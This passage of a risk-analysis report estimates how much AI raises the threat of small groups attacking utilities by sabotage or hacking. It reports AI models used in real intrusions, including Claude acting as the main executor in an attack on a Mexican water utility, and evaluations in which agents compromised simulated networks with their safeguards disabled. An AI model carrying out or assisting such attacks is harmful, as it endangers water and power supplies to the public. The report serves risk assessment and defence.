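As of late 2026, cheap drones themselves probably account for most of the risk that drones add, and AI for perhaps a quarter or less. This is a guess, because neither American case caused an outage and the public accounts don't suggest that advanced autonomy played a part in either. GAO's test doesn't settle the question, because its investigators stopped at the plan. A safe trial could measure the uplift from autonomy directly, which sightings and military successes cannot do. It would compare how well beginners complete a harmless delivery task with an ordinary camera drone and with one that guides itself, and how many aircraft each person can manage.

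## AI-assisted cyberattacks on utilities by small groups

A hacker can attack a utility from another country and needs no materials beyond a computer, while someone who attacks with a drone still has to launch it near the site. An AI system can also do much of the hacking. If AI greatly lowers the bar for low-resource attackers, it will most likely do so for cyberattacks.

The baseline rate of cyberattacks that cause outages in North America is very low. Ball told Congress in December 2025 that no known cyberattack had cut off any customers there. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported in March that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, though a senior energy official told McDonnell that the grid's expansion was giving attackers more targets. No public report since then appears to describe a North American blackout caused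 by hackers, so Ball's statement probably still holds.

Hackers have caused blackouts elsewhere, but the clearest cases involve states. In December 2015, Russian state hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours, after preparing for at least six months. The outage totaled at most 1.4 million customer-hours, about a quarter of the maximum for the Berlin sabotage of January 2026. Hackers with a government's resources therefore probably did less harm than the people who damaged equipment in Berlin.

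### Why getting into a network is not enough

A utility's office network handles email, billing and staff records. It runs much the same software as any other company's, so criminals can use the same tools on thousands of victims. An intruder there can steal data or demand a ransom, and may frighten the company into shutting down its own equipment, as happened at Colonial Pipeline.

Disrupting the operational technology directly has required much rarer knowledge. Many utilities keep it on a separate network. Few people outside the industry have worked with the specialised controllers, and each site combines them differently. The intruder also has to understand the physical process, because stopping a pump may achieve nothing if a tank holds enough water for the day, another pump takes over or an operator notices and switches to manual control.

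One person can cause serious harm if they already know how a utility's control system works. In 2000, an Australian man released about 800,000 litres of sewage into parks and rivers in Queensland by interfering with a sewage system's controls. He had worked for the company that installed them.

Intruders without such knowledge have achieved much less. In January 2024 a pro-Russian group got into the controls of small water utilities in Texas and made storage tanks overflow, spilling tens of thousands of gallons, but customers still had water. The US Treasury sanctioned two members of the group that July and said its lack of technical sophistication had so far prevented major damage. American prosecutors later alleged that Russian military intelligence had founded and funded the group, so it may not count as a low-resource attacker. But the outcome is roughly what one would expect from a small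 group with access and little expertise.

AI seems most likely to lower the barrier of expertise. Security experts told Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, that AI is reducing the time and expertise hackers need to break into these systems, but isn't fundamentally changing how they do it. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks said that attackers might once have had to obtain the equipment or study its manuals. An expert quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* made the broader claim that anyone determined enough can now learn how industrial processes work.

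Attackers are also learning without much help from chatbots. According to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, the industrial security company Dragos found that hackers no longer stopped at gaining access to critical sites, and spent part of 2025 mapping how the equipment there works together. Dragos, which tracks 26 groups that threaten industrial systems, concludes that the gap between access and physical impact is shrinking.

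Most of these experts work for companies that sell protection, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger. Their argument is still plausible, because chatbots explain manuals well. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports a more speculative worry from the security company Kaspersky, which thinks industrial firms are putting so many of their technical problems to public AI models that attackers will eventually benefit from the accumulated knowledge. That would require the models to learn from those conversations and reveal what they learned, and developers can prevent both.

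An intruder with only general knowledge also doesn't know how a particular plant is set up or how its staff will respond. They may still do damage by accident, since industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands. Accidental damage is hard to plan, though, and is a poor way to cause a long outage.

### AI in real intrusions

In the most relevant case, Claw Times reports that Dragos investigated a January 2026 intrusion at a municipal water utility in Mexico, in which the attacker used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Dragos called Claude the "primary technical executor" and found that it had identified the industrial control systems as a valuable target without being told to look for them.

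That finding matters because an attacker with AI help no longer needs to know enough to recognise the controls. Without that help, a criminal who knew nothing about water treatment could have broken into the same office network and never noticed them. But recognising a valuable system is much easier than operating it, and the finding does not establish that Claude could have cut off anyone's water.

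The campaign also shows how AI can raise N, the number of attempts. TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* reports that the same unidentified attacker targeted nine Mexican government bodies as well as the utility between December 2025 and February 2026. Ten organisations in about three months is a lot for one person, though the attacker may have been a team. Nobody has been arrested, so nobody can tell how skilled the attacker was or how many of the ten they could have reached without AI.

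On 19 August 2026 the US National Security Agency announced a joint advisory with other federal agencies about attacks on a common type of industrial controller (NSA, 2026). Hackers were using AI-generated scripts against these controllers in the United States, in sectors including energy generation and distribution, water treatment and food production. The agencies warned that attacks on poorly protected controllers could damage equipment or disrupt industrial processes.

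The hackers had mostly been preparing, though some headlines described their activity as active attacks on critical facilities. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, summarises the activity as reconnaissance, development and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks. This is evidence of more attempts, and perhaps of more effective ones later, but not yet of more outages.

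The agencies also said, according to TechRadar, that AI-generated scripts were "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. They had presumably examined the scripts, so this is better evidence than a general opinion. It would be most relevant to low-resource attacks if people with little training had written the scripts, but the identity of the hackers is uncertain. CyberScoop pointed out that the alert did not mention Iran, although the government had blamed Iran for a recent campaign against water systems. If a state was responsible, AI may only have saved time for people who could have written the scripts anyway.

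The damage from the 2026 campaigns was limited. TechRadar reports that a July attack on the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota showed signs of Iranian involvement. Sabin reports that in some of the American towns attacked over the summer, hackers changed the water pressure and officials told residents to boil water as a precaution. She also cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers had caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, with no effect on the wider electricity supply. A grid that follows the N-1 rule should keep running after losing one plant.

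It is unclear how much AI contributed to any of these attacks, but their outcomes still help estimate C, the harm from a successful attack. Hackers with suspected state backing caused pressure changes and precautionary notices, so a small group that reached the same systems with an AI's help would probably not cause much more harm.

### Tests on simulated industrial systems

Two sets of tests come closer to measuring what AI can do by itself. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, October 2026) describes research by Frenos, a cybersecurity company. Frenos gave ten AI models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to reach a set objective. The research included 2,520 attempts to build a complete attack plan.

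| Models | Share of attempts that produced a complete plan |
|---|---|
| Three best-performing models | About 90% |
| Three models Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frontier models did much worse than the best three, which is odd. Refusals might explain the gap, but outsiders can't check because Frenos did not name the models. The results suggest that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how much it would help an attacker, and that an attacker who uses an open-weight model to avoid a company's monitoring would not necessarily get a much worse plan.

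Frenos averaged 252 attempts per model, so its rates are far more precise than anything GAO could conclude from four trials. But its test has the same main weakness as GAO's, because it stopped at the plan. Frenos also supplied information that a real attacker would have to collect. However, its co-founder Harry Thomas said the researchers guided the models with fairly simple software, and that better tools could have improved the results.

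AISI, a British government institute, tests AI models by having them attack simulated networks. One network, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system that takes seven steps to compromise. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed. The newest averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no model completed more than three.

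Within a few months, a model had completed all seven. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent, but the exact rate matters less than how quickly the result changed.

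AISI's latest test used Zero Energy, which is a simulated company network and not a power system, despite its name. It has stronger security than an earlier simulation, The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

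| Simulation | What it represents | Best reported result | When reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company network | 6 of 10 attempts | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | 3 of 10 attempts | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | Better-defended company network | 12 of 12 attempts | December 2026 |

Almost anyone could afford the computing. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

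A defended utility would be harder to attack than these simulations. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the AI began with access to the network, nobody was trying to stop it, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had stronger controls but still no security team watching, and Thesis9 notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start. At a real utility, a failed attempt may lead staff to disconnect the network, and operators can often run equipment by hand.

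Some real networks are poorly defended, however. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. This doesn't show that the models could have operated a water plant. But a small utility with no security staff may resemble the simulations more than it resembles a large power company.

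AISI also switched off the OpenAI models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so the public versions should be less helpful to ordinary users. Open-weight models make this protection temporary. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A long run on the company network cost an estimated $46 with one open-weight model and $1.19 with another, versus about $85 with the closed models used for comparison.

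If that gap holds, by about the middle of 2027 people will be able to run a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra without any company monitoring its use. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent large jumps. Even if they take twice as long, many utilities will still be using the equipment they have today.

### What a $100 billion attack would require

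Better hacking alone does not cause a national blackout. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, estimates that an AI-enabled attack would have to cut power to some 100 million people for about a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That would be around ten thousand times as disruptive as the worst cyberattack on a grid so far.

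Assuming two and a half people per connection, that is 40 million customers for 168 hours, or about 6.7 billion customer-hours.

| Event | Customer-hours |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack in Ukraine, 2015 | At most 1.4 million |
| Berlin sabotage, January 2026 | At most 5.4 million |
| Northeast Blackout, 2003 | About 500 million |
| GovAI's $100 billion attack | About 6,700 million |

GovAI considers two ways to reach that scale. The attackers could physically damage critical grid equipment, or they could start a cascade and then keep the power off. A blackout from a cascade alone usually ends within a day or two, so to make it last a week, the attackers would have to keep interfering while thousands of people tried to restart the grid.

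GovAI found no single technical obstacle on either route whose removal would make the attack possible. The limit seems to be the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The United States has thousands of utilities with different equipment, so an intrusion that works at one may need adapting for the next. The attackers would also have to stay hidden at every target until the last one was ready.

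A calculation with invented numbers shows how hard that is. If an attack needs simultaneous access to 50 utilities, and each has a 5 percent chance of discovering the intruders beforehand, the chance that none does is about 8 percent. The true chance could be lower, since utilities warn each other. Ball told Congress that E-ISAC often issues bulletins and holds industry-wide calls within hours of a major event. The chance could also be higher if many utilities shared the same weakness and the attackers moved quickly.

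The obvious objection is that AI is becoming able to handle coordination. Companies already run AI agents in large teams, and three people with a thousand capable agents would not be a small group in the usual sense. GovAI responds that AI that could enable lower-skilled people to launch such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. It therefore concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around it alone.

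This is a good argument about where to put safeguards, but it doesn't show that the grid would be safe once such AI exists. It also applies better to states than to small groups. GovAI notes that the most capable states may already be able to carry out the attack, but fear of retaliation or escalation deters them outside open conflict, so the effect of making it easier for them is unclear. An anonymous small group has less to fear from retaliation, and lack of ability may be the main thing stopping it.

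GovAI thinks attacks causing $10 billion in damage are "qualitatively easier" and may provide a more useful threshold for deciding when an AI model needs extra safeguards. At the same damage per customer-hour, $10 billion would correspond to about 670 million customer-hours, slightly more than the 2003 blackout. That blackout started by accident, and nobody had to keep the power off afterwards. The important difference may be that an attack on that scale might only have to start a large cascade, while a $100 billion attack would also have to sustain it.

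Even the smaller attack would be more than a hundred times as large as the Berlin blackout, and deliberately starting a cascade requires data on power flows that outsiders rarely have. A low-resource attacker is very unlikely to succeed with the AI of 2026. But AI developers would see warning signs of the ability to carry out this attack much earlier than signs of the ability to carry out the larger one, so the smaller attack is the better one to test for.

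### Hacking compared with physical attacks

AI lowers the bar more for hacking than for physical attacks. The burglars in Pierce County needed no expertise, so a chatbot could have done little to help them. Expertise was the main obstacle to disrupting operational technology, and AI can both supply some of it and do the work. Within months of RAND's hacking trial, AI agents could solve the same challenges almost unaided, while nothing comparable has happened with physical sabotage.

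Hackers can also fail without serious consequences, so throughput uplift (more attempts), as Murray and colleagues call it, matters more here than in physical sabotage. If an AI agent has a 1 percent chance of disrupting any one small utility, someone who uses it against 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

AI lowers the bar more for hacking than for physical sabotage, but sabotage was already much easier, so this doesn't make hacking the greater danger. Small groups have repeatedly cut power to tens of thousands of people by damaging equipment, and none is known to have done so by hacking. The most likely result of an AI-assisted intrusion in the next year or two is a local disruption at a small water utility, perhaps with a precautionary boil-water notice. Many such disruptions would still be costly, and could cut off supply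 if staff could not run the equipment by hand.

### How far faster defence helps

Defenders also use AI. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses: making systems harder to break into, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The first is already happening on a large scale. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that developers of the Linux kernel, which runs much of the world's computing, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

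As of early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws, which was some evidence that defence was keeping up. But on 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools. It added that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

Utilities benefit less from faster fixes than most companies do. They cannot simply switch off a water plant to update its controllers, and an update can disrupt the service. Many operators are also short of money and staff. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported in May that makers of industrial equipment had been left waiting while other companies got early access to a model that could help them find flaws. Even if equipment makers get access and find a flaw,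 someone still has to install the fix at each site.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This seems especially true of operational technology. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, while a utility that lets an agent change its controls risks causing an outage itself. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026).

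Faster defence probably offsets much of AI's effect at large power companies, which have security teams and can replace weak equipment, but much less at small utilities. The most useful protections for small utilities are fairly cheap and don't depend on fixing software before attackers can exploit it. The August advisory recommended keeping controllers off the internet wherever possible and restricting who can use them. Staff who have practised running the plant by hand can keep the water flowing even when an intruder gets through.

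## An estimate of the added risk

Murray and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the AI risk nonprofit SaferAI, have published perhaps the most detailed attempt to estimate how much AI multiplies the harm from hacking. Nobody seems to have done the same for physical sabotage, so an estimate for sabotage has to use rougher numbers.

### How SaferAI gets its multipliers

SaferAI's models use the formula H = N × p × C, where H is the expected harm per year, N is the number of attempts per year, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and C is the cost of each success. N is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year. In their model of ransomware attacks on small companies, the baseline is 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year. About 6.4 percent of the attempts succeed and each success costs roughly $0.8 million, so the expected harm without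 AI is about $102 million a year.

The estimate measures AI capability by scores on two hacking tests. Cybench has 40 tasks of the kind used in hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. An expert looks at a test task and estimates how likely attackers would be to complete a given step if they had an AI that could solve that task and every easier one. Comparing these estimates with the baseline gives the multipliers. Each expert also gives a range, and a computer draws many combinations of values from those ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

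Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the ransomware model, giving their estimates in two rounds with a discussion in between. Covering one model this way costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks, according to SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight models, including the two on infrastructure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

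### Results for attacks on infrastructure

One infrastructure model covers a utility with about 500,000 customers, and the other covers a utility with 7 to 9 million. In both, late-2025 AI raised expected harm, and a hypothetical AI that could solve all the test tasks raised it further. For the large utility, according to the simulated experts, 2025 systems could not yet help much with the most sophisticated work. Better AI added more attackers at the large utility than at the small one, but successful attacks rose less there.

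These results don't apply to low-resource attackers, because both models assume hackers from the most capable state organisations. Murray and colleagues left out amateur attacks on infrastructure because they considered them unrealistic, so the harm from any such attacks that AI makes possible would need a separate estimate.

The infrastructure results may also be too low. On the ransomware model, which both humans and Claude assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in harm was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. The humans also made mistakes, and one estimated a value with AI at a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

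Other assumptions push the estimates up. The risk models assume that attackers get past every safeguard and that defences stay constant while AI improves. The estimates are also out of date. The best AI in the study solved 55 percent of Cybench, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93 percent and rejected the test as too easy to be informative.

### What expert judgement can establish

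Researchers call this structured questioning expert elicitation. Its main benefit is making every assumption visible, so a critic can say which number is wrong. SaferAI's summary compares the method with the first big American study of reactor accident probabilities, from 1975. The nuclear regulator partially rejected that study's findings in 1979, but the study had correctly identified seemingly minor events as major contributors to the risk. The Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events.

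Elicitation cannot show that the numbers are right. SaferAI has not yet checked its models against real incidents, and agreement among experts proves little if they share a mistake. The virologists who forecast the laboratory trial greatly overestimated how well novices would do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to calibrate their estimates. There is very little such data on grid sabotage.

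They also criticise the common assumption that a model's inputs are independent. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that could be related, and most current models treat every pair as unrelated. But an attacker who is good at one step is often good at the next, so multiplying separate averages can give the wrong result.

The baseline will also become harder to measure, because investigators will find fewer attacks that clearly happened without AI as it spreads into everyday work. Jackson and colleagues think trials with recruited participants may become the only way to estimate uplift. The American sabotage cases from before chatbots therefore become more valuable.

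A commenter on SaferAI's summary doubted that the method was worth the trouble and thought experts would do better if asked directly for the total damage, partly because the number of attacks may jump once they become very profitable. This is a good objection for ransomware, but it applies less to people who sabotage a grid for political reasons. Separate inputs also at least let readers see which one drives the result.

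### Inputs for physical attacks

For physical attacks on the American grid by low-resource attackers, plausible baseline values are:

| Input | Value | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, attempts per year | 10 | Inferred | Public cases suggest a few to a few dozen |
| p, share that cause an outage | 20% | Assumed | No good record of failed attempts exists |
| C, harm per success | 0.5 million customer-hours | Inferred | Observed outages in Utah, Moore County and Pierce County |
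| Cost of one customer-hour | $60 | Inferred | A published estimate for Texas |

Multiplying the first three inputs gives H = 1 million customer-hours a year, or $60 million. None of the inputs is directly observed, but C was chosen using three outages that were. Those outages totaled at most 4.8 million customer-hours, or about half a million a year over the ten years from 2013 to 2022. The baseline therefore includes about another half a million a year for attacks that got less attention.

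The cost of an outage is uncertain. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory that runs the main public calculator of outage costs, estimates that a 24-hour outage for every customer in Texas could cost tens of billions of dollars. Texas has roughly 13 million connections, so even $20 billion would be about $64 per connection per hour. GovAI's scenario, in which 100 million people lose power for a week at a cost of $100 billion, implies only about $15, assuming two and a half people per connection.

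The cost of an outage depends heavily on the type of customer. The calculator values a household's outage partly by what people would pay to avoid it, while commercial and industrial customers lose more than $4,000 per outage in every state, according to ORNL's *Analysis shows power outages cost US electricity customers billions*. An attack on a business district could therefore cost far more than one on a suburb of the same size.

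The calculator covers local outages of up to 24 hours (T&D World, *Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory Help Utilities Understand Power Outage Costs*, 2025), so using its figures for the four-day outage in Moore County is an extrapolation. But $60 seems a better central value than $15 because most of the American attacks caused outages of a day or less.

### Three cases

All the effects of AI in this table are assumed.

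| Case | Effect of AI | Added customer-hours a year | Added cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster planning | a = 1.05, b = 1.02, c = 1 | 71,000 | $4 million |
| Modest uplift | a = 1.2, b = 1.3, c = 1 | 560,000 | $34 million |
| Rare multi-site attack | Yearly chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 | 200,000 | $12 million |

AI mainly saves attackers time by speeding up their planning. A few people who would have given up carry on, and the police have slightly less time to find attackers. Expected harm rises by 7 percent.

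With modest uplift, AI adds two attempts for every ten and makes each attempt 30 percent more likely to succeed. The 30 percent is about the gain in the invented example of the five obstacles when detection stays the same. Expected harm rises by 56 percent, because 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56. I keep c at 1 because there is no good evidence that AI advice makes an outage larger or longer.

In the multi-site case, ordinary attacks stay unchanged, but a small group attacks several sites and cuts off a million customers for about four days. The loss is roughly 100 million customer-hours, or $6 billion, a hundred times the yearly baseline. If the chance of such an attack without AI is 1 in 1,000 a year, it adds 100,000 customer-hours to expected yearly harm. If AI triples that chance, expected harm rises by another 200,000 customer-hours.

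Tripling is a guess, but small improvements compound when several attempts must all succeed. If an attack needs nine independent successes, raising the chance of each from 50 to 56.5 percent triples the chance of all nine. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also found a rough tripling in a survey of experts on a different danger, a self-spreading program that causes at least $10 billion in damage. The survey was small and provides little evidence about sabotage.

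The result depends almost entirely on the starting probability. Tripling a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year adds an expected 20,000 customer-hours a year, or $1.2 million, while tripling 1 in 100 adds 2 million, or $120 million. The added risk can therefore be much smaller than in the faster planning case or more than three times as large as with modest uplift. The size of the blackout is also uncertain, but less so, since even the Northeast Blackout of 2003 was only about five times as large as the one assumed here.

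Neither history nor the published grid simulations can show which probability is right. If the true chance were 1 in 100 a year, there would still be a 61 percent chance of going fifty years without such an attack.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the modest uplift case, which adds $34 million a year, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Status | Range tried | Added cost a year |
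|---|---|---|---|
| N | Inferred | 3 to 36 attempts | $10 million to $121 million |
| p | Assumed | 5% to 50% | $8 million to $84 million |
| C | Inferred | 0.1 to 1.6 million customer-hours | $7 million to $108 million |
| Cost of one customer-hour | Inferred | $15 to $120 | $8 million to $67 million |
| a | Assumed | 1 to 1.5 | $18 million to $57 million |
| b | Assumed | 0.8 to 2 | −$2 million to $84 million |
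| c | Assumed | 1 to 1.5 | $34 million to $80 million |
| Multi-site attack, chance without AI | Assumed | 0 to 1 in 100, tripled by AI | $34 million to $154 million |

The table overstates how much N, p and C each affect the total, because the public record constrains their product more tightly than it constrains any one of them. Thirty-six attempts a year with a 20 percent success rate would cause about seven outages a year, averaging half a million customer-hours each, and the press would almost certainly have noticed. If N is really 36, then p or C must be lower than assumed, and the total changes much less than the table shows.

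No such check exists for the AI multipliers, of which b matters most. If b fell below 1 because chatbot records led to more arrests, AI could slightly reduce the harm despite encouraging more people to try. The chance of a multi-site attack has the largest effect of any input.

### Storms and the $1 billion threshold

American customers lost about 850 million customer-hours to outages from all causes in 2022. Storms and other major events caused more than half of that. Modest uplift would add less than a tenth of a percent, or about 13 seconds per customer per year. If a stormy year brings one more hour of outages per customer than a calm one, that hour is more than 250 times as large as the increase from modest uplift. AI's effect on sabotage would therefore not show up in national outage statistics unless it were far bigger than in any of these cases.

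The same percentage increase would matter more in Germany. Assuming small groups cause 4 million customer-hours of outages a year there, a 56 percent increase would add about 2.2 million, over a fifth of Germany's unplanned outages in a normal year.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, provides a different comparison. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, part of the definition of a catastrophic risk is that a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anterola and colleagues caution against treating this threshold as a yearly expected loss. An expected loss of $34 million a year could come from a few small attacks every year or from a $1 billion disaster about once in thirty years.

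The known American attacks fall far short of the threshold. At $60 per customer-hour, the Moore County outage cost at most about $260 million, and most outage costs are lost business and inconvenience, not property damage. The Metcalf repairs cost a little over $15 million, less than a sixtieth of $1 billion. But the hypothetical multi-site attack could qualify, because a four-day blackout for a million customers might well kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

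Even then, sabotage by a person who had used a chatbot for planning would probably not count. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law covers incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crimes an AI commits autonomously, or loss of control over an AI. An AI agent that hacked a utility without meaningful human supervision might qualify. The policy of xAI, the developer of Grok, is more relevant but still leaves out physical sabotage. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage and named cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.

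Estimates for cybercrime overall are far larger. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model capable of a complete network intrusion would need its effective exposure cut to about 1.5 percent of the public-access level to keep added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies about $67 billion of added harm a year with public access, roughly two thousand times the modest uplift estimate for sabotage. Their inputs are illustrative and mostly concern crimes such as fraud and ransomware, but a large gap would remain even if either estimate had big errors.

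### Why people could reasonably disagree

Someone who expects little added risk can argue that the baseline is low, and that AI would have to multiply it many times over for attacks to do as much harm as storms. Attackers have carried out attacks without chatbots, and many plots fail for reasons that better information can't fix. No publicly known grid attack has yet depended on AI to succeed. On this view, b is close to 1 and the chance of a successful multi-site attack is tiny with or without AI.

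Someone who expects a large added risk could accept that the baseline is low but object that it describes the wrong attacks. Most of the harm may come from a rare event that has not happened yet, and several small improvements could multiply its probability. Current AI is far more capable than the systems in the trials and may be better at coordinating a complicated plan. Companies cannot monitor how people use open-weight models. The shortage of electrical transformers could also prolong the outage after an unusually destructive attack.

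The cost estimate may also be too low, because customer-hours omit some serious losses. Tesla's estimated losses from the 2024 sabotage near Berlin were several times the $60 million yearly baseline for the whole United States. The baseline also does not include a separate value for deaths.

The two sides disagree mainly about b, the chance of a multi-site attack without AI, and how far AI multiplies that chance. The low estimate is more convincing for ordinary attacks, because the public record limits how high the baseline could be and shows how little knowledge these attacks require. Neither side has good evidence about multi-site attacks. Details from solved cases and trials with harmless tasks could narrow the range for b. Estimating the probability of a large blackout would require power-flow studies of several simultaneous losses under normal conditions, and an estimate of how often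 a small group could cause them. Grid operators and governments could do much of that work confidentially and publish only the overall probability.
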